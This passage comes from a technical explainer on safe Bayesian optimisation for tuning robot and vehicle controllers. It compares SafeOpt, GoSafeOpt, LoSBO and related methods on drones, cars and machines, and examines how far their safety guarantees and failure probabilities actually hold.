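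Once the set of certified policies has stopped growing, the best policy in it, a*, is still a possible maximiser, because its upper bound can't be below another certified policy's lower bound. Its interval is narrower than ε, so its lower bound is at least f(a*) − ε. The engineer keeps the policy with the highest lower bound, so the return of that policy is also at least f(a*) − ε.

### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

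Berkenkamp and colleagues left L out of their experiments because it is hard to specify for a real drone and the kernel already includes a smoothness assumption. Apart from the initial safe set, they certified a policy only if its own lower bound μ(a) − β s(a) was non-negative for every constraint.

In the worked example, this rule certifies the same three gains. It would certify 0.5 only once the lower bound at 0.5 itself rose from −0.20 to zero. A good result at 0.4 helps raise that bound, because results at neighbouring gains are correlated.

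The safety guarantee still holds, since it depends only on valid confidence bounds. But Berkenkamp and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that this version explores the whole reachable set. The certified set can also shrink from one trial to the next, because the algorithm no longer intersects the confidence intervals. Finding the expanders takes more computation, because for each candidate the program adds an imaginary measurement at the upper bound and counts how many new policies the updated model would certify.

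LoSBO uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the noise for safety. An engineer who already trusts her kernel and norm bound can instead use a method that leaves out L, which removes one assumption that could be wrong.

### Exploring first and optimising later

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first ignores the return and tries the expander with the widest confidence interval for any constraint. Once these intervals are narrow enough, it uses GP-UCB to choose trials within the certified set.

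This avoids comparing the return with the constraints, so their units don't matter. The engineer may not have to measure the return during the first stage. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors could begin by asking the patient only whether a treatment is comfortable. The second stage can use any standard method, including one that learns from preferences between two treatments instead of scores.

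In simulations on a grid of 625 policies, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good policies sooner. However, the constraints varied only a tenth as much as the return, which puts SafeOpt at a disadvantage unless the widths are rescaled. The comparison also included the method of Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, which limits the risk of each trial separately. To match a joint failure probability of 10 per cent over 100 trials, Sui and colleagues allowed it a risk of 0.1 per cent per trial, which made it too cautious to find the optimum.

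StageOpt then chose patterns of spinal-cord stimulation to help a tetraplegic patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The experiment involved only one patient and didn't compare StageOpt with another algorithm. The method also assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time, but recovery or practice during the ten weeks may account for some of the improvement.

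A StageOpt run that is cut short may end before optimisation begins. StageOpt also defines expanders more strictly than SafeOpt-MC does, because a single policy must be able to certify the new one on every constraint. Suppose a new policy has one neighbour with plenty of room on rotation and another with plenty on tracking error. The two neighbours together could certify the new policy, but if neither could do so alone, StageOpt wouldn't mark either as an expander and might never measure them accurately enough to certify it.

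### Crossing a gap with a backup policy

All these methods assume a trial can't be interrupted, so they can't cross an unsafe gap between two safe regions. But on a real robot, an engineer can watch the trial and hand control to a policy she trusts before the robot violates the safety constraint.

*GoSafe* begins with ordinary SafeOpt, always starting the robot from the same state. When this yields no more useful trials, it also starts the robot from other states to learn which policies can recover from which states. It then tries policies that aren't certified as safe, switching to a backup policy if the robot reaches the edge of the states it knows how to recover from. Trying them earlier would mean interrupting many trials for lack of known backups. The paper demonstrates the method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a rotating arm.

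GoSafe has to search a grid of states as well as policies. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) say in *GoSafeOpt* that more than three state dimensions is already a challenge for it, and a quadrotor has twelve, covering position, velocity, tilt and rotation. Their algorithm finds backup policies without a separate search. A policy that was safe for a whole trial was also safe from every state it passed through, and it will be safe from any of those states again, however the robot gets there. Each safe trial therefore adds many pairs (a_s, x_s) of a policy and a state from which it is safe.

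GoSafeOpt runs SafeOpt until it has finished with the current region, then tries the most uncertain policy outside the certified set. At each check during the trial, with the robot in state x, it looks for a stored pair that satisfies

$$l_n^i(a_s) \ge L_x\left(\lVert x - x_s \rVert + D\right) \quad \text{for all } i \ge 1$$

L_x limits how fast the constraint changes with the state, and D is the farthest the robot can move between two checks. With a lower bound of 0.30, L_x = 1 and D = 0.05, a pair qualifies only if the robot is within 0.25 of its stored state. If no pair qualifies, the stored policy with the largest remaining margin takes over. The switch is still in time because a pair qualified at the previous check, with enough margin to last until this one. A policy that finishes its trial without an intervention must be safe, so GoSafeOpt certifies it and starts a new SafeOpt search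 from it. GoSafeOpt sets aside policies that needed an intervention and may retry them once it has more backups.

This needs more assumptions than SafeOpt. The constraint must depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on total energy wouldn't work, because a trial can exceed it even if each policy alone stays below it. The theory also assumes the robot is deterministic, so it doesn't cover a drone in gusty wind. Sukhija and colleagues handle noisy state measurements by adding a safety distance and a further failure probability, but their result covers only a single check. A ten-second trial with 100 checks per second has 1,000 checks, so guaranteeing the whole trial with Boole's inequality would require a tiny failure probability for each check.

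Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach a target, and a grid search showed that the safe settings of its two parameters formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in its starting region and hardly improved on the initial policy. GoSafeOpt crossed into the other region and came within 0.007 of the best return on the grid. On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe (roughly four unsafe trials in 4,000), against 100 per cent for SafeOpt. The unsafe trials occurred in GoSafeOpt's SafeOpt stage, not during the jumps, and Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed similarly if it had started in that region.

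In a second simulated task, with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials. Constrained Bayesian optimisation that tolerates violations reached about the same return but had more than fifteen unsafe trials on average.

The engineers tuned three stiffness gains on the real arm so that it would follow a path close to a wall. They ran each method three times for 50 trials. GoSafeOpt followed the path better than SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for more parameters, and neither method had an unsafe trial. In at least one trial, the arm headed for the wall and a backup policy steered it away. For two of the three gains, GoSafeOpt chose 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, the highest allowed.

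Sukhija and colleagues can't prove that this task has separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may just have jumped ahead to settings that SafeOptSwarm would have reached with more trials. The evidence that it can cross a gap between safe regions therefore comes from the simulation, while the hardware test shows that jumping can save trials. Sukhija and colleagues also used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the kernel parameters and β, which an engineer without a model of her drone couldn't do.

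### Sharing data between conditions

The best gains may depend on things the engineer doesn't choose, such as the battery level or the weather, or on the task, such as how fast the drone has to fly. Berkenkamp and colleagues call such a variable a *context* z and multiply the kernel for the policies by a second kernel for the contexts:

$$k\big((a,i,z),(a',i',z')\big) = k_a\big((a,i),(a',i')\big)\; k_z(z,z')$$

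Data from one flight now help predict the outcome of another if both their gains and their contexts are similar. In each trial, the algorithm takes the context as given and chooses only the gains.

In the quadrotor tests, the context was the reference speed, with a length-scale of 0.25. With a Matérn kernel, the correlation between the same gains at 1 and 1.25 metres per second is 0.48, but between 1 and 1.8 it is only 0.03. Data from slow flights therefore can't directly certify gains for a fast one. Berkenkamp and colleagues always flew at the highest speed for which the model had certified some gains, and used each flight to certify gains at a slightly higher speed.

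The safety guarantee covers all contexts together, provided that γ in the formula for β allows for measurements in any of them. Running SafeOpt separately in ten conditions with δ = 1 per cent each would only limit the total risk to 10 per cent, and the runs would share no data. The contextual version also requires at least one certified policy for every context that comes up. The engineer can't always ensure this, since a sudden storm may create a condition with no certified policy. In that case the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert.

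### Tuning more than a few gains

SafeOpt checks every policy on a grid. With 50 values per gain, the grid has 2,500 policies for two gains and more than 15 billion for six. Some methods avoid the grid. SafeOptSwarm adapts which candidates it checks, LineBO searches along one line through the parameter space at a time, and LoS-GP-UCB, from *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, runs a local search from many random starting points.

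Having more gains also means that each trial provides less information about the rest of the space. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for roughly 6 to 20 parameters with SafeCtrlBO, an algorithm that models each function as a sum of parts that depend on one gain, two gains and so on. Suppose two policies differ in only one of six gains, by three length-scales. An ordinary squared exponential kernel gives them a correlation of 0.01. A kernel that adds up six equal one-gain parts gives 0.84, so a flight with one policy provides much more information about the other. The additive structure makes the safety assumption stronger. If two gains are harmless separately but unstable together, a model that leaves out their interaction can lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe pair.

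SafeCtrlBO works in two stages like StageOpt, but it doesn't compute the expanders. It tries the most uncertain policy among those whose lower bound is just above the safety limit. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to searching the outermost explored region only under certain geometric conditions. Without those conditions it is a heuristic, but a poor choice among certified policies can only waste trials. In their hardware test, it cut the time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds.

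The test used an electric motor whose speed controller has six gains, and each method had five runs of 100 trials. The initial controller scored 11.7. The best controllers scored 28.8 with SafeCtrlBO, 23.7 with a swarm version of StageOpt, 21.4 with SafeOptSwarm, and between 12.2 and 14.7 with three versions of LineBO.

None of the safe methods broke a threshold in earlier simulations with two, six and ten parameters. On the motor, SafeCtrlBO and SafeOptSwarm each recorded 39 violations over their 500 trials, and the StageOpt version recorded 61. Wang and colleagues say that most of these were slow or inaccurate responses, and that they saw no damaging behaviour under the limit on control energy, which protects the hardware. But the algorithms treated all the thresholds as constraints, so the joint guarantee over those constraints failed. Wang and colleagues advise against relying on safe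 Bayesian optimisation alone to protect a drone, which an unsafe controller can crash.

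## A tuning run on a quadrotor, and later hardware tests

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. Overhead cameras measured its position, and SafeOpt, running on a laptop, chose the gains for each new trial in less than a second, so the drone could fly trial after trial without anyone stepping in. Beforehand, the team had to choose everything SafeOpt relied on, including the flight task, the constraint and the Gaussian process settings.

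### Thirty flights with two gains

The first task was to move one metre along one axis during a five-second flight. The search covered 10,000 combinations of the two gains, starting from (−0.4, −0.4). The only constraint was a minimum return, and at this stage the return penalised violent motion.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set the minimum at 95 per cent of the starting controller's performance. Using the starting performance itself would have meant that no flight could be worse than what the engineer already had, but as they explain in their 2015 paper, the algorithm then couldn't have certified any nearby gains. The lower confidence bound is always some way below the estimate, so a policy that performs exactly at the limit fails the test. (The formula in both papers has a sign that would make the starting gains unsafe, but the intention is clear from the text.) A lower minimum would have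 let the search expand faster but allowed worse flights.

The first three flights used gains close to each other and to the starting values, and established a small safe region. The next flights used more widely spaced gains and expanded that region. Towards the end, the algorithm tried finer variations around the best gains. After 30 flights, the model covered the whole safe region, and no flight had fallen below the minimum. The best controller made the one-metre move quickly and smoothly, but the papers show this only as flight paths and don't quantify the improvement.

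### The crash with a performance-only constraint

The second controller computes the acceleration it wants from the errors in position and velocity:

$$\ddot{x}_c = \frac{e + 2\zeta\tau\,\dot{e}}{\tau^2}$$

Here e is the reference position minus the drone's position, and ė is the rate of change of e. The two policy parameters are the time constant τ, which sets how quickly the drone corrects a position error, and the damping ratio ζ. The search started at τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. A shorter time constant makes the controller more aggressive, so at τ = 0.3 the drone reacts to a position error nine times as strongly as at the start.

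The task was the same one-metre move, but the return now measured only tracking error, and the minimum was 75 per cent of the starting performance. As the search moved to shorter time constants, the model classified settings down to τ = 0.3 as safe. The team stopped the run after the first serious crash.

The guarantee in this run was that no policy would track much worse than the starting one. It didn't cover oscillation, because the constraint didn't include it. A drone can shake violently and still stay close enough to its reference on average for its policy to satisfy the constraint and count as safe. If the shaking then brings the drone down, the tracking error jumps. The true function therefore changes abruptly where the kernel assumes a gradual change, and good scores just before the jump give no warning of it. Berkenkamp and colleagues don't report whether the drone stayed near its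 reference or crashed on the last flight. A smaller δ would have helped little in either case, because it would have widened the margin on tracking error, where the aggressive policies were already well within the limit.

When a second constraint limited the peak angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, the search tried higher damping ratios instead of pushing the time constant down. The extra damping kept the rotation moderate, which allowed slightly shorter time constants, and the search stopped before it broke the limit. The best setting was in the corner of the safe region with short time constants and high damping.

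This manoeuvre allowed a true margin of at most about 0.1 radians per second under the limit. With the team's settings and β = 2, a policy with that margin needs about five flights to be certified from its own measurements alone. Flights at neighbouring settings reduce that number.

### Flying a circle, then flying it faster

The next task was to follow a point moving around a circle of 1 metre radius at 1 metre per second. The team kept the rotation limit and replaced the minimum performance with a limit of 0.2 metres on the root-mean-square tracking error. Because the drone always faced the centre of the circle, any rotation about its two horizontal axes indicated a problem. The tracking limit applies to an average over the flight, so a drone could be exactly on target for three quarters of the flight and 0.4 metres away for the rest, and still meet it. Such a limit wouldn't keep a drone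 clear of a wall.

The team then wanted to find the highest speed at which the drone could still meet both limits. They treated speed as a context and worked up from slower flights. Adding speed to the return instead would have made the algorithm explore the safe settings at every speed.

This took the drone to 1.8 metres per second. Holding the circle at that speed takes 3.2 times as much sideways acceleration as at 1 metre per second. Ignoring air resistance, the drone must tilt by about 18 degrees instead of 6. The motors were then at their limits, and at any higher speed the drone would have exceeded the tracking limit.

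### Why the team fixed the kernel settings beforehand

Each function needed three numbers before the first flight:

| Function | Prior spread κ | Noise level σ | Length-scale ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, first controller | 5% of starting performance | 10% of starting performance | 0.05 |
| Tracking error, second controller | 20% of starting error | 5% of starting error | 0.05 |
| Peak rotation, second controller | 0.25 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s | 0.2 |

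The team chose these settings using their judgement about the drone. They expected to improve the second controller by roughly 20 per cent, so they set κ to that value. The cameras were accurate, so σ for the tracking error mainly covered differences in where the drone started. They expected the function for the second controller to be rougher than for the first, and chose its settings more cautiously.

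The ratio κ/ℓ matters most for safety because it determines how steep the function typically is under the model. The rotation settings imply that changing the time constant by 0.05 typically changes the peak rotation by about 0.09 radians per second. That is nearly the whole margin available, so the model can certify only small steps. A larger κ or a shorter ℓ makes the search safer but requires more flights. For the second controller, the settings were more cautious than necessary for the real drone.

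Refitting the settings to the data during the run would have been risky. The first few flights in a safe search are close together, so their scores are likely to be similar. Similar scores suggest a long length-scale, which would lead the model to classify controller gains as safe even when they are far from any the drone has flown. Later flights might correct the estimate, but the drone could crash on one of them. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier applications of SafeOpt that refitted the settings during the run and had safety violations as a result.

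The 2015 and 2016 papers define the settings for the first run differently. The 2015 paper takes the percentages relative to the starting cost. With those values and β = 2, the drone would need about 20 flights at the starting gains just to certify those gains, which is hard to reconcile with a run that covered the whole safe region in 30 flights. The 2016 paper takes the same percentages relative to the starting controller's margin above the minimum, which is twenty times smaller than the starting cost. A single flight is then enough to certify gains about one length-scale away.

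### What a run without a failure shows about δ

The team set β to 2 without deriving it from a failure probability δ, so there is no stated probability to check. Suppose an engineer had instead chosen δ = 5 per cent and flown the same 30 safe trials.

She would learn very little from the run about whether she got what she asked for. The joint guarantee applies to whole runs, so each run is one observation, however many flights it contains. At 95 per cent confidence, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. A clean run is also only 1.9 times as likely at a failure rate of 5 per cent as at 50 per cent. To demonstrate a rate below 5 per cent with the same confidence, she would need 59 clean runs in a row.

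Counting flights instead of runs gives the same answer. If the flights were independent, 30 flights without a failure would rule out a risk above 9.5 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. But at that risk, 95 per cent of 30-flight runs would include a failure.

It is also hard to be sure that a run never violated the safety constraint, because the engineer sees only noisy measurements of g(a). Suppose a policy's true peak rotation is 0.55 radians per second, above the limit of 0.5. With normal noise at the level the team assumed for rotation measurements, there is a 31 per cent chance that the measurement falls below 0.5 and the policy passes as safe.

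Repeating whole runs is much easier in simulation. Menn and colleagues tested their own algorithm and SafeOpt-MC in a simulator of a car's steering, with one, two and three parameters, and ran each algorithm 100 times on each version of the task. Neither violated the safety constraint in any run. For each version, this puts each algorithm's failure rate below 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for the simulated car.

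### Machine tools and cars

After the quadrotor, researchers applied safe tuning to industrial machines. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned a positioning stage, a machine that moves a part along a rail with errors of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The stage uses a *cascade controller*, in which an outer loop corrects the position by setting a target speed for an inner loop. They tuned four of the controller's gains with β = 3 and at most 100 trials. They limited position error, and also limited vibration by capping the strongest component of the speed error between 140 and 1,250 hertz. Their version of SafeOpt achieved 30 per cent better tracking than another safe method.

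Their main concern was computing time. Each trial on the stage took 1.2 seconds, but after 50 trials, a version of SafeOpt that searched a grid of policies was taking 20 minutes to choose the next policy. They stopped it after four hours and replaced the grid with a numerical optimiser that searches for the next policy directly.

Menn and colleagues tuned the steering of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed track, at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. One constraint required the car to stay within two metres of its planned path. The other addressed the problem that had surprised the quadrotor team. A steering controller can follow the path closely through the bends and still oscillate on a straight. To provoke this failure, the software simulated a one-metre deviation from the path on every lap and measured how sharply the car turned in response. The rate of turn had to stay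 below 0.2 radians per second.

Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO to several constraints, and its guarantee also involves no δ. The team estimated the Lipschitz constants from simulations and experience with the controller. With each parameter scaled from 0 to 1, they assumed L = 1.5 and a noise limit of 0.1 for the turning constraint. Even a lap with no turning would then leave a usable margin of only 0.1, so one lap could certify only settings within 0.067 of those it tested.

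The car kept driving between trials, and the algorithm picked the next setting while the current lap was still under way. The team first tuned one parameter for 15 trials, which improved performance by 70 per cent over a cautious starting value. They then started from one of the safe settings they had found and tuned all three parameters for 13 trials, which improved performance by 28 per cent over that setting. Neither stage had a violation. Communication faults sent some wrong measurements to the algorithm, and the team takes the result as a sign that the method is robust. But the safety proof wouldn't apply after a false reading with an error above the noise limit.

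### A race car that broke its limit

*Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a 1:28-scale model race car. The car used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next stretch of driving by minimising a cost. The methods tuned two weights in that cost, which penalise deviations from the middle of the track. The return was the negative lap time, and the only constraint was that a lap must not take much longer than the first one.

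The lap-time constraint again concerns only performance, and was mainly meant to exclude weights that made the car crawl or stop. Here, though, the planner has the track boundaries built in as separate limits.

Their algorithm, COAT-MPC, picks as its goal the setting that might have the best return among those that could still be safe. It then looks at the certified settings whose returns haven't yet been estimated accurately, and tries the one closest to the goal. It explores only towards the goal, unlike SafeOpt, which tends to explore the whole safe region, and it stops when its estimate of the return at the goal is accurate enough. All the methods with a Gaussian process used β = 5. In the paper's notation, β is the square of the number of standard deviations, so the bounds were about 2.2 standard deviations wide on each side.

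Over three runs, COAT-MPC needed about 22 trials per run and broke the limit once in total. SafeOpt used 70 trials per run and broke it 16 times, not much better than GP-UCB, which ignores the constraint and broke it 21 times. Averaged over the runs, the best lap took 6.49 seconds with COAT-MPC, 6.52 with SafeOpt and 6.82 with GP-UCB.

Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues suggest that an outside factor, such as noise in the car's estimate of its position, may have caused COAT-MPC's one violation. If so, the setting may have been safe on average, which is all the theorem covers. The theorem would then still hold, even though the car had crashed or driven a very slow lap.

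The hardware results so far look like this:

| System and method | Parameters | Runs and trials | Performance | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first controller, SafeOpt | 2 | 1 run of 30 | Improved, no figure given | 0 |
| Car steering, first stage, MCLoSBO | 1 | 1 run of 15 | 70% better | 0 |
| Car steering, second stage, MCLoSBO | 3 | 1 run of 13 | 28% better than new start | 0 |
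| Model race car, COAT-MPC | 2 | 3 runs of about 22 | Best lap 6.49 s | 1 |
| Model race car, SafeOpt | 2 | 3 runs of 70 | Best lap 6.52 s | 16 |
| Electric motor, SafeCtrlBO | 6 | 5 runs of 100 | Score up from 11.7 to 28.8 | 39 |

Some violations were more serious than others. On the motor, most were only poor responses, and Wang and colleagues say the violations there occurred mainly while the algorithm was testing the edge of the certified set. The best motor controller cut the overshoot from 11.8 to 1.0 radians per second, while the settling time hardly changed.

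The runs without violations are also the short ones. SafeOpt broke the limit in 7.6 per cent of its trials on the race car. If the trials were independent, a method with that failure rate would complete 15 trials without a violation about 31 per cent of the time.

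## When the real failure rate exceeds δ

A few runs on hardware can't show whether an algorithm keeps its failure rate below δ, but a simulation can, because the experimenter knows the true constraint function and can repeat the whole run thousands of times with new noise. Fiedler and colleagues did this for SafeOpt in 2024. With a valid β, they saw no failures. The failure rate on the worst function was 29 per cent with the usual constant and 13 per cent with a norm bound that was too low.

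### What goes wrong with β = 2

Their first test evaluated only the confidence bounds, without the search. They generated 100 random functions of a single parameter, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level. They checked whether the bounds with β = 2, the value from the quadrotor tests, contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

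The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must have clustered on certain functions. Together, the two figures imply that a failed data set came, on average, from a function on which about 83 per cent of data sets failed. An engineer with one drone has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is an easy one.

The bounds fail because β is fixed at 2 regardless of the norm. The first term in the formula for β is the norm bound B, so for functions of norm 10 the formula always gives a β above 10. With κ = 1 and β = 2, the bounds start at −2 and 2, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

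For the second test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. All its other settings were correct, and its Lipschitz constant was about 10 per cent above the function's steepest slope. On one function, which they picked because it caused many violations, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe input. Choosing such a function is fair because the joint guarantee is supposed to hold for every function within the norm bound.

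An average of 3.95 per cent of runs across all 100 functions had a violation, although the bounds failed on 27 per cent of data sets. A wrong bound leads to a violation only if it makes an unsafe policy look safe and the search then tries that policy. The correct Lipschitz constant also limited how far the search could move because of one mistake.

### A norm bound that is too low or too high

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the constant with a valid β, using the formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. On the same awkward function, with δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, none of the 10,000 runs had a violation, but 1,338 runs did when the algorithm was given a norm of only 2.5.

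A β based on the wrong norm can look cautious. If the regression uses the true noise variance, the formula gives a β of at least 5.5 for B = 2.5, which is larger than the constants of 2, 3 and 4 used in published work. With the true norm, it gives at least 13.

These are the results over all 100 functions. The last column measures the final return on a scale where 0 is the safety threshold and 100 the function's maximum:

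| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Return reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75 |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76 |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

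In the second row, the average failure rate is below the promised 1 per cent even though the norm bound is four times too low. The guarantee still failed for one function, whose failure rate was thirteen times δ, but the average alone does not show this.

The first column shows what happens when B is large. SafeOpt can leave its starting policy only if the lower confidence bound there is high enough to certify a neighbour. With σ = 0.1 and λ = σ², the margin β s(a) after one flight is 0.62 for B = 2.5, 1.37 for B = 10 and 2.36 for B = 20. Few starting policies exceed the safety threshold by that much. The engineer can shrink the margin by flying the starting gains again, but to bring it below 0.5 she would need 8 flights with B = 10 and 24 with B = 20. In one example from Tokmak and colleagues, the algorithm could not certify any policy when the norm bound was five times too large.

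So she can't choose a huge B to be safe, and she has no good way to choose a moderate one either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. One formula treats the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid wiggles. That helps with intuition, but an engineer who knows roughly where her drone begins to shake still can't say whether the norm is 5 or 50. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as people use them, provide cautious behaviour rather than hard safety guarantees.

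### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a hard noise limit E for safety. After a flight with policy a and a measured constraint value ĝ(a), LoSBO certifies every policy a′ for which

$$\hat g(a) - E - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0$$

If the drone measures 0.5 and she has set E = 0.1 and L = 2, this certifies every gain within 0.2 of the one she flew.

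The safety proof goes flight by flight. The starting policies are safe by assumption. For any newly certified a′, with ε the error in the measurement at a,

$$g(a') \ge g(a) - L\lVert a - a' \rVert = \hat g(a) - \varepsilon - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge \hat g(a) - E - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0$$

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the equality follows from the definition of the measurement, the next step uses ε ≤ E, and the last step applies the rule. No step involves probability, so the guarantee is deterministic. If L and E are right, every trial in every run is safe, and there is no δ to exceed.

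In the table, LoSBO had no violations with the same β = 2 that made SafeOpt fail. It also reached the highest return and almost always got started, since narrow bounds encourage exploration and can no longer cause violations. But Fiedler and colleagues gave both methods an advantage by computing the true norm and the steepest slope from the test functions, which an engineer can't do for her drone.

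There is no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable policy. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the confidence bounds to decide which policies count as safe, which LoSBO doesn't do. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, but they found none in their tests.

If E equals the largest possible error, a safe policy near the limit can still produce a reading below zero. The engineer may mistake this for a violation and stop the run unnecessarily. Setting E to twice the largest error prevents these false alarms but makes the steps smaller. Fiedler and colleagues did this in their experiments.

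Normal noise has no largest error, so a guarantee that assumes errors never exceed E can still fail. The chance that at least one of 30 readings is too high by more than E is 4 per cent with E = 3σ and 0.1 per cent with E = 4σ.

Tokmak and colleagues regard a Lipschitz constant L as about as hard to obtain as a norm. L is easier to picture because it is a bound on the function's slope, but that slope can be extreme where a system loses stability. In their example, a system's distance from its resting position is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. After 350 steps, the distance is 3 per cent of its starting value if the multiplier is 0.99, and 33 times its starting value if the multiplier is 1.01. L must be large enough to bound the slope there, even if the function is nearly flat throughout the region the search mostly explores.

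### Estimating the norm from the flights

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate B after every trial from random functions that fit the measurements, using 1,000 functions in their experiments. Each function is a sum of kernel bumps. Some bumps make the function pass through the measurements to within the noise, and the others have random positions and random heights between −1 and 1. As measurements accumulate, the functions can vary less between them, so their norms and the estimate of B fall.

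With the paper's settings, B is large enough only with probability 90 per cent, so for δ = 0.01 the whole run is safe with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.99 = 89.1\%$$

A failure rate of up to 11 per cent is far above the δ = 0.01 used to compute β, so an engineer who reported only that δ would understate the risk.

All of this depends on the true function's norm coming from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low in only two cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds. They built the artificial functions from random bumps as well. And with 500 random bumps, before the measurements restrict them much, a typical norm is

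$$\sqrt{500 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 13$$

where 1/3 is the average squared height of a bump. Every test function was therefore smoother than a typical random one at the start. Doubling the range of heights would double this figure, so the first estimates of B owe more to the design than to the drone.

Tokmak and colleagues say openly that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that their method in effect puts a prior on the function.

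They also estimate separate norms for small cubes around the policies already flown. The steepest part of a constraint function often lies in the unsafe region, and a local norm doesn't have to account for it, so the algorithm can take larger steps. Each cube can also have its own fine grid, which helps when there are more parameters.

In six simulated control tasks, their algorithm had no violations and improved the return in every task. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated the threshold, which in one task meant crashing a lunar lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. On hardware, they tuned two gains of the controller that balances a Furuta pendulum. All 30 trials were safe and the controller improved considerably, but this was a single run, as with the quadrotor.

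A norm estimated from measurements alone tends to be too small. Suppose the engineer has a single exact reading of 1. The smoothest function through it is one kernel bump with norm 1, but a function with norm 1,000 could pass through the same point. In general, the smoothest function that fits exact data has the smallest norm of any that fit, so its norm can't exceed the true function's norm. More data can raise this lower bound but can't provide an upper bound.

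Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the way the lower limit rises. As the measured points get closer together, it approaches the true norm. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory says that the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the spacing h. Their first algorithm fits the curve

$$\lVert \mu_h \rVert^2 \approx c - c' h^{p}$$

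to the squared norms of the smoothest fits μ_h at several spacings, and takes √c as the norm. The second adds up the expected future increases to estimate an upper bound.

Wenzel and colleagues tried three kernels on sin(2πx) over the interval from −1 to 1. The function's true norm is 4.5 with the roughest kernel, 21.192 with the middle one and 64.7 with the smoothest. With the middle kernel, the first algorithm gave 21.190 and the second gave 21.288. In one case where the true norm was known, the second algorithm's result was too low by only 0.00007, although Wenzel and colleagues write that this never happened.

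The engineer can't use this method during a tuning run. It needs exact measurements on a dense grid over the whole domain, with up to 513 points for one parameter and 6,561 for two, and every point would have to be safe to test. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate at will, such as the control law of a simulated chemical reactor, for which the paper estimates a norm of 46. If she has a simulator of her drone, she could estimate the norm there and add an allowance for the difference between the simulator and the real drone, though she would again have to judge how large the allowance should be.

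### Accepting a controlled share of violations

*Online conformal prediction* adjusts error bars according to how often they have been wrong. It does not use the norm or the Lipschitz constant, and it gives up the goal of no violations. For a target violation rate of 5 per cent, a simple rule widens the error bars by 0.95 of a step after each violation and narrows them by 0.05 of a step after each safe trial. Over a long run, these adjustments balance only if about one trial in twenty is a violation.

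*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* builds its algorithm SAFE-BOCP on this idea. If the engineer can measure the constraint exactly, the share of unsafe trials stays at or below her target α, whatever the constraint function looks like. If her measurements are noisy, she can mistake a violation for a safe trial, so a second version of the algorithm adds caution and keeps the share below α with probability 1 − δ.

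This is consistent with the earlier argument that no method can explore safely without assumptions, because a learner that is allowed occasional failures can test points outside the initial safe set. The target α must be above zero, and well above zero in a short run. With 30 flights, α = 5 per cent allows one violation. Any α below 3.3 per cent allows none, and without assumptions a learner can be confident of having none only if it hardly ever leaves the starting gains.

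For a company screening drug candidates, one of the paper's examples, a known share of failures may be tolerable.

### Drift, outliers and refitted settings

Even if B, L and σ are correct, the theory also assumes that the drone doesn't change. Batteries age and propellers wear, so gains that were once safe may become unsafe. SafeOpt would keep treating them as certified, and surprising readings wouldn't widen its error bars.

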